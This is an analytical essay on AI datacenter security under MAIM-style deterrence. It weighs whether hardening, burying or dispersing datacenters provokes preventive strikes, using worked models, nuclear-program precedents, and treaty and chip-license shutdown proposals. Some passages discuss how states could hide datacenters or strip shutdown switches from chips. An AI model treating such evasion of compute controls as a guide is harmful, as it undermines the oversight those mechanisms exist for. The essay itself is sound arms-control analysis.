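Suppose a rival can choose one of two attacks. A cyberattack has a 40% chance of stopping the project, and a missile strike has an 80% chance. The rival expects to lose 5 by launching the cyberattack and 60 by launching the missile strike, including the risk of war. As before, L is what it expects to lose if the project succeeds. The table shows the rival's best choice, assuming that strong cybersecurity rules out the cyberattack and that burial and air defense cut the missile strike's chance of success to 20%.

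| Expected loss (L) | No protection | Strong cybersecurity only | Cybersecurity, burial and air defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 12.5 | No attack | No attack | No attack |
| 12.5 to 75 | Cyberattack | No attack | No attack |
| 75 to 137.5 | Cyberattack | Missile strike | No attack |
| 137.5 to 300 | Missile strike | Missile strike | No attack |
| Over 300 | Missile strike | Missile strike | Missile strike |

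Cybersecurity stops a moderately worried rival from attacking at all. It causes a missile strike only if the rival is worried enough to risk a war but would otherwise have chosen a milder attack. The numbers behind this result are illustrative, but the pattern is fairly general.

Stronger cybersecurity may also make the rival more worried. The commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's essay describes stealing an AI model as arguably a maiming attack, because it narrows the gap between states. A government that expected to keep up by stealing models might tolerate a lead that would otherwise alarm it. If theft became impossible, that government would expect to lose more, perhaps enough to make a missile strike seem worthwhile.

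Stuxnet is probably the closest precedent. According to later press accounts, American officials hoped it would help persuade Israel not to bomb Iran's nuclear sites. It damaged Iran's nuclear program without ending it, and in 2025 both Israel and the United States bombed the sites. A milder option such as sabotage may therefore delay violence without preventing it.

Some observers expect a rival whose cyberattacks fail to give up sabotage rather than turn to missiles. A reader who commented on Delaney's essay suggests that AI systems could make a project secure enough to defeat cyberattacks, and that China might then be reluctant to escalate and might speed up its own project instead. On this view, cybersecurity would end MAIM. The reader thinks China is very likely to use the milder forms of sabotage, but puts the chance of direct strikes at only about 20%.

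If a rival did turn to violence, its remaining options would be unusually dangerous. Delaney notes that the United States apparently could not tell whether China's longest-range missiles were carrying nuclear or conventional warheads, so an attack meant only for datacenters could look like the start of a nuclear war. A rival that couldn't damage the buildings might also attack the people who work in them. Delaney's list of possible attacks includes frequent assassinations of leading AI researchers.

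Dispersal could push a rival toward a more extreme attack, such as detonating a nuclear weapon high above the United States. The resulting electromagnetic pulse could damage power grids and electronics over a huge area, and spreading datacenters across the country would offer little protection against it. Such an attack would harm the whole population as well as the AI industry, so a government would have to be desperate to try it.

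### Protection for one side or both

The effects of protection may depend heavily on who has it. Suppose the leader in an AI race has a 70% chance of finishing first if neither side attacks, and the laggard has 30%. One attacks the other's datacenters, and the victim retaliates against the attacker's. Each attack has an 80% chance of knocking an exposed project out of the race and a 20% chance of knocking out a protected one. If both projects survive, the original odds apply.

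| Who is protected | Leader finishes first | Laggard finishes first | Neither finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 19% | 17% | 64% |
| Only the leader | 75% | 9% | 16% |
| Only the laggard | 15% | 69% | 16% |
| Both | 61% | 35% | 4% |

If neither side's datacenters are protected, an attack by the laggard lowers its own chance of success but cuts the leader's from 70% to 19%. A laggard that mainly fears the leader's success might accept that loss, which is how MAIM's threat is supposed to work. Mueller compares the trade to a chess player giving up a rook to take the opponent's queen.

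Protecting only the laggard creates the greatest temptation to attack, because the laggard can more than double its chance of winning by attacking. A state with very little AI computing to lose is in a similar position even if it protects nothing. Protecting only the leader removes the laggard's reason to attack datacenters, since an exchange of attacks would make the leader slightly more likely to win. But it also removes the laggard's main way of restraining the leader, so the laggard might steal the leader's models, threaten something other than datacenters, or race faster and take more risks.

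If both rivals' datacenters are protected, neither side gains much by attacking, and the race continues. The nuclear comparison is most misleading here, because once both superpowers had secure retaliatory forces, neither could win a nuclear war and extra weapons made little difference. Two protected AI projects can both keep advancing, and one of them may still gain a decisive lead or lose control of its system. Mutual protection is therefore reassuring if AI changes the balance of power gradually, but if the race itself is the main danger, protection mostly prevents anyone from interrupting it.

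Who attacks first makes no difference in this example, because destroying a datacenter doesn't disarm its owner. All four cases would therefore look equally stable by the Cold War measure, which compares striking first with striking second. But that measure leaves out the main danger, that a state may prefer an exchange of attacks to letting the race continue. Who attacks first would matter if armed forces came to depend on the same datacenters, since a first strike could then weaken the retaliation.

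The United States may already be close to the case where only the leader has protection. Mueller observes that the size and variety of the American AI ecosystem make it hard to attack effectively, and China has much less computing to spare. American companies built their datacenters to get power and serve customers, but a Chinese planner considering an attack to stop the American lead would face much the same problem as if the companies had built them to survive a war.

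## Could starting to protect datacenters provoke an attack?

Starting to bury a large AI datacenter could provoke an attack, even though the finished bunker might discourage one. Construction would probably take years, and satellites would show the digging long before the rock protected anything. A rival that thinks it may one day have to stop the AI project could decide to strike before the bunker is finished.

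An attack provoked by starting to protect datacenters would be preventive, meaning that a state attacks because it expects its rival to be more dangerous or better protected later. A state makes a preemptive attack because it thinks its enemy is about to strike. Karl Mueller, in the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, notes that a preemptive war may be legal, while a preventive one usually isn't.

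Israeli leaders have worried for years that Iran would bury its nuclear program beyond the reach of their bombs, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu gave this as a reason for the 2026 war. Attacks on nuclear programs are therefore the best available, though imperfect, test of whether starting to protect datacenters could provoke an attack.

### Why states fight wars that both would rather avoid

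War destroys things that both sides value, so two rivals should usually be able to find a settlement they both prefer to fighting. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* attributes some of their failures to a commitment problem, in which a good settlement exists but one side can't be relied on to keep it. A rising state may promise to be content with its present share, but nobody can hold it to that promise once it is strong enough to demand more.

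Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a simple version of this argument. Suppose a rising state has a 40% chance of winning a war today and will soon have a 70% chance. A war would destroy 20% of whatever the two states are disputing. The declining state can expect:

- If it fights now: 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% of the original value
- If it waits: at most 44%, because the rising state could then get 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% by fighting and will accept no less

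The declining state does better by fighting now because the rising state would abandon an even split as soon as it could get 56%. Both would prefer a permanent even split to war, since the rising state can expect only 32% from a war today.

If both states care enough about the future, the declining state prefers war when:

- Δ × (1 − d) > d

Here Δ is the increase in the rising state's chance of winning, and d is the share that war destroys. In the example, 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, which is more than 0.2. If the chance of winning rose by only 20 percentage points, the left side would be 0.16, which is less than 0.2, and the states could settle. Powell finds that large, rapid shifts in power also explain wars over first-strike advantages and strategic territory.

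War can start this way even if neither state is aggressive or misinformed. Fearon stresses that the declining state fights because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, not because it fears an attack. So an owner's assurance that a bunker is purely defensive may be true and still fail to calm a rival.

An AI project might make its owner much stronger, and a bunker would also take away the rival's means of stopping it. Delaney argues in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* that the commitment problem is unusually severe with AI. A state that breaks a treaty normally risks losing trade and allies, but one with a decisive advantage would have little to fear from anyone. He thinks a country that alone developed superintelligence would more likely than not gain such an advantage. A reader who had looked into the question put the chance below 10%, mainly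 because reliably disabling a rival's nuclear forces would be very hard. If the reader is right, the shift in power is probably too small to justify a war, with or without bunkers.

Fearon also describes two conditions that would remove the pressure to fight. A rising state can limit or share its new strength, as European powers sometimes did when they gained territory and let others gain some too. A declining state would have no need to fight early if it could commit itself to resisting later demands.

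He doesn't claim that fear of decline usually causes wars by itself. In 1914, worry about Russia's growing army made German leaders more willing to risk a war, but they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

### How a closing window changes the calculation

Suppose a government is watching a rival's AI project that has a 30% chance of bringing the rival dominance. That would cost the government 100. Attacking would cost it 20, mostly through the war that might follow, and would stop the project 80% of the time. On average:

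- Attacking now costs 20 + (0.3 × 0.2 × 100) = 26
- Waiting to learn more, and attacking only if the project turns out to be dangerous, costs 0.3 × (20 + 0.2 × 100) = 12

Waiting is much cheaper because there is a 70% chance that the government never has to attack.

Now suppose the rival starts hardening its datacenters, which will cut the chance of stopping the project later to 20%. The expected loss from a late attack would then be 20 + (0.8 × 100) = 100, which is no better than letting the project succeed. The expected loss from waiting is therefore 0.3 × 100 = 30, so attacking immediately is better. The table shows how this choice depends on the strength of the protection.

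| Chance that a later attack succeeds | Average cost of waiting | Average cost of attacking now |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 12 | 26 |
| 60% | 18 | 26 |
| 40% | 24 | 26 |
| 33% | 26 | 26 |
| 20% | 30 | 26 |

The government attacks now only if it expects a later attack to have less than about a one in three chance of succeeding, so modest protection doesn't provoke an attack.

However, this result is sensitive to the assumed cost of war. If war costs 25 instead of 20, attacking now costs 31 and waiting costs 30, so the government waits even though its opportunity to attack is shrinking. The two options cost the same when war costs 24, and no government could estimate the cost of a war with a superpower that precisely.

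An early attack must also be likely to end the project permanently. With a war cost of 20, it beats waiting only if the chance of that is more than two-thirds. The model of strikes on national computing suggests that an attack on a large AI program would probably only delay it. The owner would also have a strong reason to rebuild underground.

The example assumes that a government that waits will recognize the danger in time. If it thinks it has less than about a 22% chance of doing so, attacking now is better for it than waiting, even if the datacenters stay vulnerable. Secrecy can therefore remove the option of attacking later as effectively as hardening can.

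If a bunker to protect a datacenter will take five years to build, a rival can spend most of that time learning about the project and still attack before the bunker is ready. The risk of attack is probably greatest near the end of construction. Air defenses may shorten the dangerous period because they take less time to set up.

### Osirak and the program that replaced it

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, an above-ground, French-supplied research reactor near Baghdad. Prime Minister Menachem Begin argued that Israel had to act before the reactor started up, because bombing it after that would spread radiation from its fuel over Baghdad. The danger to the city's people would in effect have protected the reactor once it was running.

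Iraq remained interested in nuclear weapons after the raid destroyed its reactor. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that Iraq had been drifting toward the ability to build a bomb, and that the attack led Saddam Hussein to back a determined secret program. Iraq switched to enriching uranium at scattered, concealed sites. By one widely quoted estimate, the program grew from 400 scientists to 7,000. American planners knew of only two important nuclear sites when the Gulf War began in 1991, but inspectors later found more than 20.

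Defenders of the raid reply that Iraq still had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. But it might not have had one even without the raid. Dan Reiter points out in a 2005 study of the raid that Osirak was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons and that French technicians and international inspectors would have been watching the reactor.

Israel had more lasting success in 2007, when it bombed a disguised reactor in eastern Syria shortly before the reactor was due to start operating. Syria never rebuilt it. Syria had relied on North Korean help to build the reactor, whereas Iraq had many scientists of its own. The United States and China would be much more like Iraq, since each could rebuild an AI project with its own experts.

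### Iran's mountain sites

Iran began building the Fordow enrichment plant in about 2006, and Western leaders revealed it in 2009. By 2012 Israel's defense minister, Ehud Barak, was warning that Iran would soon enter a "zone of immunity", with so much of its program underground that Israeli bombing would achieve little. The United States had larger bombs and would be able to strike effectively for longer, and the Obama administration urged Israel to wait.

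Barak was right that Israel would struggle to destroy Fordow alone, but the approaching deadline was not enough to start a war in 2012. A 2015 agreement halted uranium enrichment at the plant, but President Trump withdrew from it in 2018, and Iran resumed enrichment there the following year. American bombers hit Fordow in June 2025, nine days into an Israeli air campaign and 13 years after Barak's warning.

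The second war fits the closing-window argument better. In December 2025 Iran said it was no longer enriching uranium anywhere, according to Fortune (2025). Israel Hayom (2025) reported that Netanyahu said Iran was trying to revive its nuclear program, but he wasn't sure it had decided to "cross the line". Israel and the United States attacked two months later. Netanyahu then told Fox News that Iran had started building bunkers that would make its missile and nuclear programs "immune within months". His war aims, quoted by JNS, included removing both threats before Iran could bury them too deep to bomb.

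This closely resembles the worked example. A government that was unsure of its rival's intentions attacked because it expected to lose the chance. But leaders who are justifying a war have an incentive to make the deadline sound close, and Netanyahu also gave other reasons, including creating conditions for Iranians to win their freedom.

The choice of targets also raises doubts. Pickaxe Mountain, near the Natanz enrichment plant, best fits his description. In 2020, after an explosion wrecked a workshop at Natanz, Iran blamed sabotage and announced plans to build in the nearby mountains. Ynet's *'Deeper, larger and more fortified'* (2026) reports that both wars left Pickaxe Mountain untouched. The site is at least 80 meters deep, and even the most powerful bunker-busting bombs may not reach it. If so, the attackers may already have missed their chance to destroy it.

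Ynet's *Iran's 'insurance policy'?* (2026) reports that satellite images in July 2026 showed little movement at Natanz, Isfahan and Fordow, which the United States bombed in 2025, while the site at Pickaxe Mountain kept growing. *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (Bermudez, 2026) found more building work at Pickaxe Mountain in 2026 than at any earlier time.

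Ynet's *IAEA detects new activity at Iran’s fortified Pickaxe Mountain nuclear site* (2026) reports that in September the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency said inspectors still didn't know what was happening inside Pickaxe Mountain. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran's Pickaxe Mountain sees construction surge as US weighs underground strikes* reports that the United States was looking for ways to strike underground sites. Two wars had damaged much of Iran's nuclear program, but the work that continued was at a site harder to destroy and closed to inspectors.

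### Attacks that governments considered and rejected

A study limited to actual attacks would exaggerate the danger, because governments have also considered attacking nuclear programs and decided against it. The Kennedy and Johnson administrations debated whether to attack China's nuclear program before it could test a bomb. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson reconstructed the debate from declassified documents in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000). In 1963 an American envoy raised China's program with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, who showed no interest in joint action.

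A 1964 State Department study argued that an attack on China's nuclear program would probably delay it by only a few years, and that American intelligence might not know of every important site. It also concluded that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power much. President Johnson and his advisers decided against an unprovoked attack that September, and China tested its first bomb a month later.

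In 1969, after Soviet and Chinese forces fought on their border, a Soviet diplomat asked how the United States would react to an attack on China's nuclear sites. The Soviet Union didn't attack them. By then China had a few nuclear weapons, and it had started moving important industries inland.

China had also begun digging a nuclear plant into a mountain near Chongqing in 1967. Work on the plant, called Project 816, continued for 17 years and stopped in 1984 before it had produced anything. Nobody attacked it, but it isn't clear how much the superpowers knew about it, so it is better evidence that burial can be slow and wasteful than that burial doesn't provoke an attack.

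The threat of retaliation can also protect a nuclear site. In 1994 the United States considered bombing North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon, but a war could have killed enormous numbers of people in South Korea, and the United States and North Korea reached a deal instead. In the 1980s India considered attacking Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta but held back, partly because Pakistan could have bombed Indian nuclear sites in return.

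### Did burial invite attacks or prevent them?

| Program | Protection | What its rivals did | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, Osirak reactor | Above ground | Israel bombed it in 1981 | Iraq built a larger secret program |
| Iraq, after 1981 | Scattered and concealed | Bombed some sites in the 1991 war but missed most | Inspectors found and dismantled the rest |
| Syria, secret reactor | Above ground, disguised | Israel bombed it in 2007 | Syria didn't rebuild |
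| China, 1960s | Remote sites, some possibly unknown to its rivals | The United States and the Soviet Union considered attacking | China built a nuclear arsenal |
| Iran, Fordow | Inside a mountain | Israel waited; the United States bombed it in 2025 | Little activity by July 2026 |
| Iran, Pickaxe Mountain | Inside a mountain, at least 80 meters deep | Left it alone in two wars | Faster construction |

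Both of the reactors that Israel bombed in isolated raids were above ground. The buried and concealed sites mostly escaped attack for longer or suffered less damage. On this evidence, leaving a site exposed seems at least as likely to invite an attack as burying it. There is stronger evidence that attacks lead states to protect their sites, since both Iraq and Iran hid or buried more of their nuclear work after it was attacked.

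There are too few cases to separate the effect of burial from other factors, and how hostile the two countries are may matter more. In a 2010 study of nuclear programs from 1941 to 2000, Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps found that governments were more likely to attack a program, or consider attacking it, if they had recently fought its owner or if the two countries' interests conflicted sharply.

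*Attacking the Atom* (2011) examined every deliberate attack on nuclear facilities from 1942 to 2007. Attacks sometimes delayed a program, though less often than earlier writers had suggested. They worked best before the threat was imminent, which is also when they are hardest to justify politically. A government watching a bunker being built would face the same difficulty, because the best time to bomb the site might be while the project still looked like an ordinary business.

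### What models of an AI race add

Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND, in *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, looked at what might push a state into attacking a rival's AI project. The newsletter Import AI quotes their four main variables:

- how large and lasting a shift in power the state expects
- how well an attack would work
- what an attack would cost
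- whether the state thinks conflict with its rival is inevitable anyway

Hardening mainly affects how well an attack would work, and the prospect of hardening matters only if the other variables already point toward war. Burdette and Demelash consider war unlikely overall, but they think a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. If they are right, hardening by the laggard may be more provocative than hardening by the leader, because a leader that had just reached AGI might want to destroy its rival's datacenters before they went underground.

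Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models a different kind of preemption, in which two developers race to deploy AGI first. A failure would be a catastrophe for both, whoever caused it. In Tan's model, the risk of this catastrophe doesn't make the developers cautious, however terrible it would be.

A simplified version shows why. Suppose deploying early has a 60% chance of winning a prize worth 100 and a 40% chance of a catastrophe that costs each side 200. Coming second brings no prize but the same catastrophe. Then:

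- Deploying first is worth (0.6 × 100) − (0.4 × 200) = −20
- Letting the rival deploy first is worth −(0.4 × 200) = −80

Both outcomes are bad, but deploying first is better by 60. A worse catastrophe lowers both values equally, so the difference stays at 60. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which developers go ahead despite an expected loss, and finds that this region grows as the catastrophe gets worse.

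The developers in this model can only deploy or wait. In reality, a state that can sabotage its rival has another way to avoid coming second. Hardening could take that option away. This can be dangerous even if the state doesn't attack before the hardening is finished, because it might respond by rushing its own system into use.

Tan proposes two remedies. One is for the winner to share the prize, which resembles Fearon's point that a rising state can avoid an attack by giving up some of its new strength. The other is to penalize a developer for unsafe deployment.

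Other models give more hopeful results. Tan describes a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which both sides can safely hold back if the harm from losing control of AI exceeds the advantage of being first. That model covers the choice each side makes before the race begins, while Tan's own model assumes developers are already racing. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also finds that growing shared risks could create conditions for cooperation. An owner that starts hardening before its rival feels committed to a race may therefore face less danger than one that starts later.

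### Where the comparison with nuclear programs fails

None of the countries whose nuclear programs Israel or the United States bombed had nuclear weapons at the time. The United States and China both have them, which changes the decision whether to attack in two ways.

Nuclear weapons make an attack more dangerous. In the worked example, suppose the only expected loss from attacking comes from the risk of a nuclear war, which would be a loss of 200. If the chance of war is 10%, the expected loss is 20 and the government attacks before the window closes. At 15%, the expected loss is 30 and the government waits. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a government might still take the risk if it thought it could keep the war limited. A rival might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of avoiding nuclear retaliation, and having these options could make an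 attack more likely.

Nuclear weapons also make falling behind less dangerous. Fearon argues in the RAND collection that even a state without AGI could threaten nuclear attack to resist demands on its most vital interests. That comes close to the condition in his earlier theory under which a declining state has no need to attack early. In the example, the loss from being dominated is set at 100. If it were less than about 83, the government would do better to wait, even as the window for attack closes.

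Leaders may not reason this way. Mueller cites Japan's decision to go to war in 1941 as a case of desperation leading to disaster, and thinks Chinese leaders might feel similarly if they expected to lose the race decisively. But he also suggests that China might be content to let American companies reach AGI first, and then copy their work and put it to better use. A government with that plan would have little reason to bomb the datacenters it hoped to learn from.

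An attacker would also have many more targets than Israel had at Osirak. Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. If an attack couldn't stop the project even now, protecting a few of those sites would give a rival little reason to attack before the work was finished.

Nuclear programs also pass through physical stages that outsiders can often identify, such as loading a reactor with fuel or enriching uranium to weapons grade. Nobody knows which stage of an AI project would make it dangerous. Barnett and Scher suggest that states could draw a red line at a model with some advanced level of hacking ability, but a rival couldn't tell from satellite images whether a model had crossed it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*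 (2026) that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so rivals are likely to disagree about who is ahead.

Uncertainty about when an AI project would become dangerous could prevent an attack or hasten one. One reader of Delaney's essay expects even superintelligence to look mostly like a harmless commercial product, with military uses that grow too gradually to alarm anyone. If so, there might never be a moment that seemed to demand a war. But a bunker is much easier to see than the progress of the AI inside it. A government unsure of that progress might treat the bunker's completion as its deadline for attacking, much as Israel treated the fueling of Osirak.

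## Could rivals agree to limit protection, and check that the limits are kept?

Rivals could agree in advance on how far each may protect its datacenters, so that neither treats the completion of the other's bunker as a deadline to act. A limit on burying large datacenters would be fairly easy to check, because digging takes years and is visible in satellite images. Limits on air defense, on the number of sites or on what a protected site computes would be harder to check. All of these limits would also leave datacenters more exposed to attackers who had not signed the agreement.

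Some researchers instead propose a mutual shutdown capability, an agreed technical way for each rival to switch off the other's AI datacenters. Both could then heavily protect their datacenters against everyone else, as long as neither could disable the switch from inside its own sites.

### What an agreement could limit

Hendrycks and his co-authors want formal understandings against fortifying datacenters, so negotiators would first have to decide what counts as fortification.

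| What the agreement limits | What satellites, heat and power use can show | What needs inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Depth and thickness | Digging, piles of rock, tunnel entrances | How much rock or concrete covers the chips |
| Air defenses | Radars and large launchers in the open | Launchers in sheds, small drone interceptors |
| Number and size of sites | Most sites above about 10 megawatts | Small or disguised sites |
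| Protection of certain AI projects only | Almost nothing | What the chips are computing |

Depth is easiest to check during construction. Intelligence agencies already use geophysical sensors to look for underground building work, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests using them to find secret datacenters. Inspectors could also measure a roof before the owner covers it. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks nuclear plants against the plans that states submit, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests similar checks for hidden rooms in datacenters. But an inspector who measures a roof also learns what it would take to break through it, and the owner would have to trust the rival not to share this.

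Air defenses are easier to see but also easier to move. A Patriot battery travels on trucks, so a state could obey a limit for years and then surround a campus with interceptors in days. A ban on burial gives a rival much more warning of a violation.

If an agreement restricted only certain AI projects, inspectors would have to monitor the chips. A rival that could monitor the chips might no longer care how well the datacenters were protected.

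Negotiators would have few precedents. The main treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union limited missiles and defenses, but not the strength of missile silos. Even permitted upgrades caused disputes. In the 1970s, American crews put shelters over Minuteman silos while working on them, and the Soviet Union complained that the shelters hid the work from satellites. The United States cut the size of the shelters by about half in 1977.

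It is also unclear how a rival would get its inspectors in. MAIM's proponents think the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspections. Abecassis, writing for MIRI, calls this circular, because the threat depends on a red line that the rival can't monitor until inspections begin. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that states won't rush to accept verification without a strong reason, and that deterrence could supply one. Even if it did, rivals would still need another way to detect violations until inspections began.

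### The same protection works against everyone

An agreement between the United States and China would not bind Iran, a terrorist group or a country at war with one of their allies. If it banned reinforced roofs and interceptors, a cheap drone could badly damage a site worth tens of billions of dollars, and few governments would accept that after the attacks of 2026. An agreement would therefore need a threshold that allowed protection against weaker attackers but not against a superpower.

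The threshold could be the speed of the incoming missile. In 1997 the United States and Russia agreed to allow defenses against shorter-range missiles if nobody tested them against targets faster than 5 kilometers per second, though the agreement never took effect. A similar rule would let the UAE defend its campus against Iranian missiles while leaving American sites vulnerable to Chinese intercontinental missiles, which arrive at about 7 kilometers per second. But it would favor China, because China could defend against the slower missiles that the United States could launch from nearby ships and bases.

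A cap on the number of interceptors would leave sites much better defended against small attacks than large ones. Suppose each site may have ten interceptors and, as in the earlier example, stops 96% of missiles by firing two at each. It would then have about an 82% chance of stopping all five missiles in a five-missile attack (0.96^5). If a superpower fired 50, the site would have no interceptors left for 45 of them. However, ten interceptors at each of the 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks would total almost 1,000, and their owners could move most of them to the few sites that mattered most.

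A limit on thickness works less well. It could allow a roof that stops a small drone but not one that stops a missile with a half-tonne warhead. Iran, China and the United States all have missiles with warheads of about that size, so a roof strong enough to stop Iran's would also stop many Chinese and American ones.

The most promising limit may be on the power a state can use underground. A limit of 20 megawatts per site would be enough to protect many government records and essential banking services, but would provide only about 1.6% of Colossus 2's computing power with equally efficient chips. A rival could roughly check the limit from the cooling equipment outside. The agreement would also need to limit the national total, since a state could link 50 such bunkers into a gigawatt network.

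Even this limit would have weaknesses. Better algorithms would make 20 megawatts more useful every year, so negotiators would have to keep lowering the limit. A state could also still keep a copy of its best model in a bunker. The large sites above ground would need nets and interceptors to stop terrorists' drones, but these defenses would also stop a rival's drones and leave the rival more dependent on missiles.

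Governments could restrict attacks instead of protection. India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and have exchanged lists of those facilities every January since 1992. Mazarr, who wants a similar pledge between the United States and China, thinks there is too little trust for promises alone to solve the problem. By making such a pledge, the two governments would also give up the threat of attack that MAIM depends on.

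### Limits on dispersal

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a treaty that would limit dispersal as part of a halt to dangerous AI development. The United States and China would lead it. Article V covers any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each state would have to:

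- move all such clusters into declared facilities within 120 days
- give an international technical body a list of the chips and their locations, and update it at least every 90 days
- keep the number of facilities low enough to monitor, and merge some if the body asks
- let inspectors in, perhaps by ensuring that they can reach every cluster within 12 hours of an international airport

Scher and his colleagues want fewer sites partly because a smaller number would be easier to monitor and, if necessary, disable. They would let large datacenters stay where they are and remain privately owned.

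Article V does not ban bunkers, so a buried datacenter would apparently comply if inspectors could enter it. The article also does not require remote siting. Scher and colleagues reason that states could probably shut down a datacenter without harming many bystanders, and that many datacenters are already near cities. Hendrycks and colleagues, who recommend avoiding cities, are more concerned with missile strikes.

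States seem more likely to accept such limits during a halt than during a race. The draft also bans training runs of more than 10^24 operations, which is less than developers used for some models in 2025. A state that accepted this ban would have much less need for new sites. Companies are spreading out to find electricity, so in a race, a cap on the number of sites would also slow their growth.

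A less demanding agreement could allow any number of sites but require states to declare each one. The 1991 START treaty similarly let the United States and the Soviet Union keep mobile missiles, but confined the missiles' bases to small areas and let each side ask the other to display its launchers in the open. A declaration requirement for datacenters would preserve a rival's knowledge of the sites better than its ability to destroy them.

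Any list of sites would also help an attacker. START's negotiators kept the coordinates they exchanged classified, but secrecy would achieve less for the largest datacenters, whose locations are already public.

### Could a state hide a site?

An owner could evade every limit described so far by building a datacenter that its rivals didn't know about. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellites reliably find datacenters above about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s. In one test, software that classified satellite images found every datacenter above that size but missed all four of the smaller ones.

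The main clue that a building houses a datacenter is its cooling equipment. A 10-megawatt datacenter can fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters, and very few buildings that small have cooling towers, so the towers would stand out. At one megawatt, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a hotel's. At a tenth of a megawatt, the whole site fits in a 12-meter container. Electricity records wouldn't distinguish such a small site either, because millions of ordinary businesses use that much power.

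These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten think rivals can't rule out a hidden site with the computing power of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though the upper end would be difficult to conceal. The upper end is about 7% of Colossus 2's computing power.

A cheater could choose among several hiding places. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, judge that a cheater would be less likely to choose the seabed than a mine or an ordinary-looking industrial building, because large training runs need constant hands-on repairs. In 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* noted that a state could also put undeclared chips in a declared server room, where only an inspection would reveal them.

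Tracking chips from the factory may work better than searching for buildings, because few companies make the most advanced chips. But it can't account for chips already sold. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to leave about a million unaccounted for.

The importance of a hidden site would depend on what the agreement restricted. If it only banned bunkers and the AI race continued, 100,000 hidden chips would be a useful reserve but a small part of a leading state's computing power. If it halted AI development worldwide, the same chips might be enough for the most advanced AI project anywhere.

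### Replacing exposure with a switch

Barnett and Scher ask what an acceptable version of "putting bombs under each other's data centers" would be. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) offer one possible answer, a system of operating licenses that would let each bloc of countries disable much of the other's AI computing. They call this a "less explosive" variant of MAIM. They don't expect states to use this power regularly, but think it would give a country that was falling behind leverage to ask the leader to slow down or share its technology.

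One version could work as follows:

1. A security processor attached to each AI chip lets it run only while it has a valid license.
2. The rival issues licenses for a fixed period, say 30 days, and signs them with a secret digital key.
3. If the rival stops issuing licenses, the chips stop when their current ones expire.

The owner can't keep the chips running by cutting off communications, which would work if the switch depended on a shutdown command from outside. Walls and interceptors don't affect the switch either, so the owner could protect the site against drones, terrorists and regional enemies without escaping its rival's control. A rival with a working switch should therefore object less to a bunker.

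If the license lasts a day, the rival can stop a dangerous project quickly, but a broken connection could shut down a whole country's AI. If it lasts six months, accidental shutdowns are less likely, but the project might be finished before the license expires.

Both sides would also have to trust the hardware. Aarne and Petrie suggest giving each chip two security processors, one made by each bloc, and locking the chip if the two disagree. Inspectors could also take apart a random sample of finished devices. If someone had tampered with 1,000 devices, testing one in every thousand would give inspectors about a 63% chance of catching at least one of them (1 − 0.999^1000). Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chip controls that could resist covert tampering by a capable government.

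A cruder switch could use existing chips, with inspectors at each site able to cut its power. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes shutdown as fairly straightforward if the AI is confined to datacenters. But the owner could expel the inspectors.

Because a switch would kill nobody directly, a government might use it more readily than a missile, perhaps at the start of a war over something else. Hospitals and banks could lose services that ran on the disabled chips. A hacker who stole the signing key might be able to interfere with the system. States would probably insist on exempting military chips, which they could then use to continue a forbidden project.

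### How walls can defeat the switch

To escape the switch, an owner would have to disable it on the chips. Suppose a site has 500,000 chips, and 2,000 technicians can each disable the switch on one chip per hour, working ten hours a day. They would finish in 25 days, so if the current licenses had 30 days left, the site would never have to stop.

If the site is exposed, the rival can bomb it during those 25 days, so the owner has less reason to try removing the switch. If the site is deep underground with strong air defenses, the rival may only be able to watch. The bunker posed no threat while the switch worked, but now it protects the technicians removing the switch. Aarne and Petrie similarly point out that a state could at any moment abandon an agreement that only verifies what chips are doing. They think such agreements could still last if both sides want them and each can respond in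 kind.

Physical protection would matter less if the switch were harder to remove. If opening a chip's casing destroyed the chip, the owner would lose the computing power it was trying to free. Bunkers would then be fairly safe to allow, but only if both sides believed that nobody had found a way around the casing. The owner of a well-guarded site could experiment on a few chips in private for years before using a successful method on the rest.

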